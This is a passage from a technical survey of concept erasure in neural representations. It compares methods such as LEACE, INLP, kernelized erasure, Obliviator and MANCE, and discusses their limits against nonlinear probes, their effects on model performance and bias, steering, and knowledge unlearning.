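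The paper proves that if a representation guards a binary concept to within $\varepsilon$ bits of V-information, the predictions of a downstream binary linear classifier also reveal less than $\varepsilon$ bits about the concept. The proof requires a *discretised* family of predictors, which can output only two probabilities, $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, depending on which side of the boundary the input falls. Applying one such predictor to the output of another gives a predictor in the same family, so the second step can't extract anything new.

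The four corners show why this assumption matters. The rule "predict woman if $x_1+x_2>1$" is right at three of the four corners, so it has 75% accuracy on a representation that is perfectly guarded in LEACE's sense. Its yes-or-no output reveals about 0.31 bits of information about gender, out of a possible one bit. This doesn't contradict Jensen's inequality, because counting errors is not a convex loss, but it does mean that ordinary linear guardedness doesn't satisfy the theorem's premise, even for a binary classifier.

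Ravfogel and colleagues also define guardedness by accuracy. If the two groups are equally large and no linear classifier beats chance by more than $\varepsilon$ at predicting the group, then any binary linear classifier's prediction rates for the two groups differ by at most $4\varepsilon$, summed over both predictions. On the four corners, the best linear classifier beats chance by 0.25 and the rule above produces a difference of 1, which equals $4\varepsilon$, so the bound can't be tightened.

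Experiments tested the theory on BERT's biography vectors after R-LACE had removed gender. For 15 random pairs of occupations, ordinary binary classifiers leaked far less about gender than the original vectors contained. Binary classifiers trained to leak gender revealed somewhat more, because R-LACE's protection did not carry over perfectly to new biographies. Softmax classifiers with 4 to 8 adversarially chosen labels, however, recovered almost all the gender information. These labels did not correspond to occupations, so the result shows that such a leak is possible but does not measure how much an ordinary classifier for all 28 occupations would leak.

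### Erasing with kernels

An obvious response is to erase nonlinearly. R-LACE's game uses the vectors only through their inner products, which a kernel can replace, as in Vargas and Cotterell's experiment. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues removed one direction from a space of 1,024 approximate kernel features. They then trained a neural network to produce ordinary GloVe vectors whose kernel features matched the erased ones. Before erasure, classifiers with any of the kernels, including the linear one, predicted a word's gender bias with over 99% accuracy.

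The method worked fairly well against a classifier with the same kernel and settings. The classifier's accuracy fell to 49% for the sigmoid kernel and for an equal mixture of kernels, 54% for the linear kernel, 59% for polynomial kernels, 69% for the RBF kernel and for a learned mixture, and 75% for the Laplace kernel.

The protection mostly failed to transfer to other classifiers. Whichever kernel the researchers used for erasure, a polynomial classifier with different settings recovered gender with 98% accuracy, an RBF classifier with 93–96%, and a Laplace classifier with 89–94%. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% every time. Only weak classifiers still scored low, with the sigmoid classifier at 49%, the linear one at 54–65%, and the equal mixture of kernels at 49–64%. After linear erasure, the polynomial, RBF and Laplace classifiers scored 93–98%, a little below the "over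 99%" in the paper's introduction.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that linear erasure in a kernel's feature space protects only against classifiers that are linear in that space. After erasure, the features can still be arranged like the four corners, which another kernel or a neural network can use to recover the concept.

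Kernelized erasure did little damage to other information. The correlation with human judgments of word similarity fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. On BERT's biography vectors, erasure with the RBF kernel reduced occupation prediction accuracy from 76.9% to 74.2%.

These results are compatible with the 2020 finding that a linear subspace captures gender bias as well as curved alternatives do. On the association between gendered names and the sciences or arts, the WEAT effect size fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 for every kernel, including the linear one. WEAT compares average similarities between groups of words, so it mostly detects differences between group means, which linear erasure removes. A neural network can also use differences in how the vectors spread around those means. Kernels bring no advantage on association tests, but this doesn't show that a linear subspace contains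 all the information about gender. The 97% recovery rate shows that the one-dimensional subspace removed here doesn't.

### Can anything stop a nonlinear probe?

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can protect a concept against nonlinear predictors in general without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data are generated. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. A vector could in principle contain the concept in encrypted form, which would make it hard to extract. This is a worst case, and nothing suggests that BERT encrypts gender. But even a method that defeats every probe tried so far may fail against a new one.

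There is also a limit that no method can avoid. Suppose an erased representation $X'$ is completely independent of gender $Z$, and $Y$ is occupation. Then

$$I(X';Y)\ \le\ I(X';Y\mid Z)\ \le\ H(Y\mid Z)\ =\ H(Y)-I(Y;Z)$$

After perfect erasure of gender, the vector must therefore lack at least as much information about occupation as occupation and gender share. The bound is in bits, so accuracy may fall by much less if the vector still identifies the most likely occupation.

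Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keep the orthogonal projection, but their method, LEOPARD, trains it to match the entire distributions of vectors for the two genders, not just the means. It measures the mismatch with a kernel that is sensitive to any difference between distributions. They used small neural networks to test what could still be predicted from the projected vectors. On GloVe, after a preliminary LEACE step, accuracy on gender fell to 51.8%, where chance is 50%. On BERT's biography vectors, a projection that kept 150 of the 768 dimensions reduced accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, where always guessing the larger group scores 53.5%. Accuracy on occupation fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. With only 50 dimensions kept, accuracy on both gender and occupation was 54.1%.

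So a linear subspace can contain nearly all the gender information that these probes can find. But the one LEOPARD found takes up over 600 of BERT's 768 dimensions and also contains much of the information about occupation. Bolukbasi and colleagues had in mind a much smaller "bias subspace".

Obliviator, a method by Akbari and colleagues, extends LEACE's zero-covariance condition to nonlinear functions. If every smooth function of the representation has zero covariance with every function of the label, the representation and label are independent. Obliviator trains a series of neural networks to reduce a kernel measure of the dependence between them, while preserving dependence on the original vector and, if available, on the labels of the main task the user cares about. Akbari and colleagues tested the method against several nonlinear adversaries and reported the accuracy of the most successful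 one. Obliviator brought that accuracy close to chance on biographies and two sets of tweets, while the best competing method left it 8 to 14 points above chance. Erasure reduced main-task accuracy less when the task's labels were available, and less for vectors from Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B than for those from BERT.

Estimates of how much information remains after erasure vary between studies. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests on BERT's biography vectors, an earlier nonlinear method called KRaM left gender predictable at only 3 points above chance. In Akbari and colleagues' tests on the same kind of vectors, every competitor to Obliviator, including KRaM, left it at least 8 points above chance. Differences in implementation may explain part of this gap, as may the stronger set of adversaries in Akbari and colleagues' tests.

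Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) ran the broadest comparison, covering 119 settings, in *MANCE*. Thirty-nine settings combine 13 language models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters with three concepts (gender, sycophancy and safety), and the other 80 involve attributes of face images. The MANCE method repeatedly trains a neural probe and moves each vector in the direction that weakens the probe's prediction. It moves vectors only along directions in which nearby natural vectors vary, on the theory that leaving the region natural vectors occupy damages other information. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a projection that removes the largest differences between the classes' covariances.

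Avitan and colleagues measured how surgical an erasure was by how much accuracy fell on a control concept, such as occupation when the target is gender. For four limits on that loss, the table shows how many percentage points above chance a new probe scored on the target in the 39 language-model settings. The last column shows how many settings had a probe score within half a point of chance, out of those where the method could stay within the limit.

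| Method | Loss ≤ 1 point | ≤ 3 points | ≤ 5 points | ≤ 10 points | At chance, loss ≤ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 13.8 | 13.7 | 13.6 | 8 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ without the restriction on directions | 5.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 11 of 32 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

The results behind these averages vary widely by concept. The two closed-form steps at the start of MANCE++ were enough to reduce the probe to chance for sycophancy, but they left it 14.8 points above chance for gender and 11.5 for safety. Correlated concepts were harder to separate, as the information bound would suggest. In the image settings with the most correlated controls, MANCE++ stayed within the one-point limit for only 19 of 40 attributes, and Obliviator for 2.

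These results are impressive, but the probe used to test for leakage was modest. It was a small neural network with 128 hidden units, similar to the probes that MANCE trains against. Each language-model setting had only 7,200 training examples, and each image setting only 1,200. Avitan and colleagues also chose the best iteration of each method using the same test data on which they report leakage, which makes all the iterative methods look better. Their figures for Obliviator are inconsistent, since it is within the one-point limit in 13 of the 39 settings in one table and in all 39 in another. They describe their results as measurements under a fixed protocol, not as guarantees.

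Caution is reasonable because earlier successes did not hold up. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* describes a BERT model trained to defeat a gender classifier. By the end of training, that classifier performed near chance, but new classifiers recovered gender with over 99% accuracy. The methods of 2025 and 2026 do much better, since they defeat newly trained probes. They make the conjecture less discouraging in practice, but they do not refute it.

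### Later layers and further training

LEACE's theorem concerns the means of one set of representations, and the next layer can make the concept linearly readable again. In the four-corners example, the sum of two ordinary hidden units, $\max(0,\ x_1+x_2)$ and $\max(0,\ -x_1-x_2)$, is 2 for every woman and 0 for every man. Belrose and colleagues therefore erase the concept again at every layer. They fit the erasers in layer order because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive, so erasers fitted separately to the unedited model may not fully remove the concept.

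Further training undermines the guarantee in a similar way. A fitted eraser satisfies $P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0$ for the covariances it was fitted to. If training changes the layers below the eraser, those covariances change and the old $P$ may no longer cancel them. Refitting the eraser during training would restore linear guardedness, but Belrose and colleagues leave open whether the network would then learn to encode the concept entirely nonlinearly.

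## What erasure does to a model's performance, behaviour and bias

Guardedness is a property of vectors, but people usually erase a concept to learn something about the model, such as whether it relied on the concept or whether it treats women and men more equally without it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested reliance by removing a concept from BERT's vectors and running the rest of the network on the edited vectors. They took a drop in performance as evidence that the model had been using the concept.

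### From erasure to use

The main experiment erased grammatical properties from BERT's last layer with INLP and measured how well BERT still predicted words. Removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9% when BERT could see the word it had to predict, and from 57.0% to 33.3% when the word was masked. Removing information about phrase boundaries slightly improved word prediction, even though a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Across the six properties in the study, a probe's accuracy was almost useless for predicting how much removing a property would hurt word prediction.

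To show whether a model uses a concept, erasure must remove that concept completely and damage nothing else. If part of the concept remains, the model may still be using it, so unchanged performance proves little. If the edit destroys other information, performance can fall even though the model never used the concept.

Elazar and colleagues controlled for damage in two ways. They deleted an equal number of random directions, which reduced accuracy only to 89.7% in the coarse part-of-speech experiment. They also gave the network the correct labels back as extra input and retrained its output layer to see whether performance recovered. Performance recovered for parts of speech, but accuracy reached only 73.8% for dependency labels. INLP had deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase those labels, and deleting 738 random dimensions reduced accuracy to 12.3%.

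Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that such damage is hard to avoid when a trained probe chooses the directions to remove. They considered a case that should be easy, in which some coordinates encode only the concept (say, gender), others encode only the main task (say, occupation), and the gender coordinates separate women from men perfectly. A max-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Kumar and colleagues proved that if occupation agrees with gender in those examples, the classifier will give occupation some weight, because this widens the margin even though it gains no accuracy. INLP then projects out a direction that includes some occupation, which mixes gender into the occupation coordinate, and later rounds cannot undo the mixing.

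One test of erasure used classifiers that had no reason to use the concept, because every example in their training data had the same value of it. Correct erasure should not have affected these classifiers. But whenever the concept correlated with the task in the data used for erasure, INLP reduced a classifier that detects contradictions between sentences to guessing, and two tweet classifiers to below 60% accuracy. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that all three relied on the concept. Stopping INLP early could make a classifier rely more on the concept. In one synthetic dataset, by the time accuracy began to fall, changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before erasure.

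Belrose and colleagues responded in *LEACE* with a much smaller edit. They repeated the part-of-speech experiment on each layer of BERT separately. INLP deleted 360 dimensions over twenty rounds and still left parts of speech partly readable, whereas LEACE deleted 17. INLP affected word prediction most at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest at layer 11.

The choice of eraser thus changed where BERT appeared to use parts of speech. Layer 11 may not be the right answer either, because LEACE leaves nonlinear traces of the concept that later layers could make linearly readable again. BERT has six layers left to do this after an edit at layer 6, but only one after an edit at layer 11.

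LEACE also doesn't escape the problem of correlated concepts. Let gender $g$ and occupation $o$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, equally often, with a correlation of 0.6, and let the vector be $(g,\ o)$. LEACE maps it to

$$(0,\ \ o-0.6\,g)$$

Before the edit, a classifier that reads only the second coordinate ignored gender. Afterwards, it scores women 0.4 and men 1.6 in the mostly female occupation ($o=1$). In this example, LEACE fails the sanity check Kumar and colleagues proposed, which is that erasure should not make a clean classifier depend on the concept. Any linear eraser that keeps the occupation coordinate would have the same problem, because it can give women and men the same mean only by subtracting what gender predicts about occupation.

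### Scrubbing every layer

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer in turn, which they call *concept scrubbing*. They scrubbed part-of-speech information from LLaMA and Pythia models, using about four million tokens to fit the erasers and another four million to measure the result. As a control, they deleted a random subspace of the same size at every layer. They also tried SAL (spectral attribute removal), an older method that achieves linear guardedness too but doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates.

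The table gives the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text. The last column is for a unigram model, which predicts each token from its overall frequency and ignores context.

| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Unigram model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
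| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues see strong evidence here that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. They also point out that using only SAL would have led to an overestimate of this reliance, because SAL does more collateral damage.

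The same may be true of LEACE. A model that had lost only parts of speech could still predict from token frequencies alone, as a unigram model does, which would give Pythia a loss of 2.66 bits per byte. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B's loss is 3.20, so its use of context must now be making its predictions worse. This is probably because its layers receive vectors unlike any in training, and the model then assigns high probability to wrong tokens. Part of the increase in loss therefore reflects how badly a frozen network handles the edit rather than how much it needs parts of speech. LLaMA's losses with LEACE stay below its unigram loss of 2.90, but this doesn't rule out similar damage.

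The random control shows that the number of deleted dimensions doesn't explain the increase, but it can't show what else those particular dimensions encoded. Giving the labels back, as Elazar and colleagues did, would have tested that better.

### Bias in vectors and bias in decisions

Belrose and colleagues also erased gender from BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios and measured the effect on a classifier that predicts occupation. For each occupation, they computed the gap in true positive rates between women and men. For nurses, this is the share of female nurses whom the classifier correctly labels as nurses, minus the same share for male nurses. Erasure reduced the root mean square of these gaps across all occupations from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its percentage of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

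But refitting the classifier to the edited vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1% and brought the gap back up to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. This matters because anyone who builds a new system on debiased vectors will train a new classifier.

This is consistent with LEACE's theorem. Linear guardedness makes a linear classifier's average scores equal for women and men overall, but true positive rates are compared within one occupation. In the example with scores of 0.4 and 1.6, the overall averages are equal, but the scores within the occupation differ. A classifier that chooses among many occupations also picks the highest of several scores, and this step can leak gender too.

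Bias measured in a model's word vectors does not reliably predict bias in its decisions. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compares WEAT scores for word vectors with two measures of fairness in applications, across several tasks and languages. It finds positive correlations only in very restricted settings, and in many cases finds a negative correlation or none. This fits the result for kernelized erasure, where WEAT scores fell by half but a neural network could still recover gender.

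The disagreement depends partly on how researchers measure bias. Orgad and colleagues had found that bias in applications correlates strongly with how easily a probe can extract gender. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the comparison with the two measurements on different datasets and found almost no correlation ($r^2 = 0.025$). On the Bias in Bios dataset, *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found a strong correlation for one variant of WEAT and weaker ones for other measures. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same metrics for pretrained models and downstream tasks, and found that biases can carry over from one to the other.

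Behavioural tests can also miss bias. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found directions in several open-weight models that represent how expert the user is. The user's gender, race and socioeconomic status affected this representation even where the models' outputs showed no disparity. Changing the representation directly altered the models' behaviour, including in a hiring task, so the bias could appear in situations the tests didn't cover.

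### Replacing a concept instead of deleting it

Cotterell's group has increasingly studied edits that change a concept's value. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) addresses the problem that a concept can be correlated with other information in a text. Suppose a model used the verb *walk* only in the plural and *go* only in the singular. Knowing the verb would then reveal the number, so removing all information about number would also remove information about the verb. To avoid this, Guerner, Liu and colleagues split each vector into its component in the concept's subspace and the remainder, then combined components and remainders from different texts, which breaks the correlation. They measured information using the language model's own next-word probabilities, so they needed no separate probe.

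They used LEACE to find one-dimensional subspaces for English verb number, French grammatical gender and four kinds of sentiment in restaurant reviews. On average, deleting the subspace removed 64% of the information about the concept and preserved 83% of the other information about the next word. The subspace alone contained only 50% of the concept information. It also contained other information, equal to 23% of the total, which is a lot for one dimension.

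Guerner and colleagues then replaced the number component with one from texts of the opposite number. GPT-2 large and Llama 2 switched between forms like *walk* and *walks* almost as reliably as they had originally chosen the grammatical form. This is better evidence that the models use the component than a drop in performance would be, because general damage would be unlikely to produce the matching verb form. For gender in a smaller French GPT-2, replacement worked even less well than deletion, which they attribute to the model's limitations.

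Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, worked out the smallest edits that make one group's vectors resemble another's. If only the means have to match, the answer is to add the difference between the means to every vector in the source group. Researchers were already steering models this way, without a proof that it was optimal. If the covariances have to match too, the best map is

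$$x' = \mu_t + W(x-\mu_s),\qquad W=\Sigma_s^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the source group $s$ and the target group $t$. Matching covariances addresses differences that LEACE ignores, such as the one between women and men in the four-corners example.

On Bias in Bios, Singh and colleagues trained a new occupation classifier after each edit. With BERT's vectors, the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.155 to 0.137 with LEACE, 0.141 with matched means, and 0.093 with matched means and covariances. With Llama-2-7B's, it fell from 0.143 to 0.133, 0.139 and 0.085, respectively. Matching both means and covariances lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for BERT and 0.3 for Llama. This method moves only some of the vectors, so the system needs a gender classifier at the point of use to select them.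 Singh and colleagues used a neural network with 96.8% accuracy.

Steering suits toxicity better than erasure, because a model that can't distinguish toxic from harmless text might produce more toxic text. Singh and colleagues sampled 25 completions per prompt from GPT-2 large and scored the most toxic one. Steering by matching means and covariances reduced the average score from 0.39 to 0.29, but perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under a larger model, rose from 24.7 to 30.7. Several methods that require extra training or gradient computation reduced toxicity more.

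### What else changes

It's hard to see an edit's side effects by comparing generated texts, because a language model chooses words at random and would write something different the second time anyway. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, solved this by holding the randomness fixed. Sampling from a language model is equivalent to adding random noise $u_t(w)$ from a Gumbel distribution to the score $\ell_t(w)$ of each possible next word and choosing the highest total:

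$$w_t=\arg\max_{w}\,\big[\ell_t(w)+u_t(w)\big]$$

The algorithm takes a sentence that the original model produced and samples noise values that would have led to it. It then runs the edited model with the same noise to show what that model would have written. The result depends on the choice of Gumbel noise, since other sampling mechanisms can give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals.

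They applied this to several interventions, including gender steering with the covariance method, and generated continuations of 500 Wikipedia sentence openings unrelated to the edits. The most precise intervention was MEMIT, which changes a stored fact by editing a model's weights. After MEMIT moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the unrelated continuations still differed from the originals by an edit distance of 10–15%. Edit distance overstates the number of separate changes, because one different word can alter everything after it. In sentences about the Louvre, more than the city changed. One counterfactual also changed the museum's founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian and its founding date from 1308 to 1108.

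Side effects also occur when the features look well separated. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) generated sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They trained linear probes and sparse autoencoders on the vectors of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. By standard correlational measures, most features responded to only one concept, though each concept was usually spread over several features. Yet steering the feature most closely associated with one concept often changed other concepts as well.

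Steering one feature hardly changed the effect of steering another, so even features that act separately can each affect several concepts. An eraser may therefore change how the model expresses a control concept even if it leaves a probe's accuracy on that concept intact, which is the usual measure of surgicality.

Recent methods for removing knowledge edit a model's weights, so the activations don't have to be edited on every run. They aim to stop the model from answering questions about a subject such as Harry Potter, whereas LEACE aims to make a label unpredictable from the model's vectors. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) introduced PISCES, which uses sparse autoencoders to find features of the subject in the feed-forward weights and suppresses them. In Gemma-2-2B, PISCES reduced accuracy to 14% of its original level on the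 erased subjects and to 84% on related subjects.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argue that such methods overlook knowledge in the token embeddings, the vectors with which a model first represents its input. Their method, EMBER, removes features of the erased subject from these embeddings too. They tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a few paragraphs about the subject. Accuracy on four-option questions returned to 70–76% with earlier methods, but only to 35% when they combined EMBER with an edit to the feed-forward weights. EMBER changed at most 0.14% of the vocabulary per subject, and the model's writing suffered mainly around words that belong exclusively to that subject.
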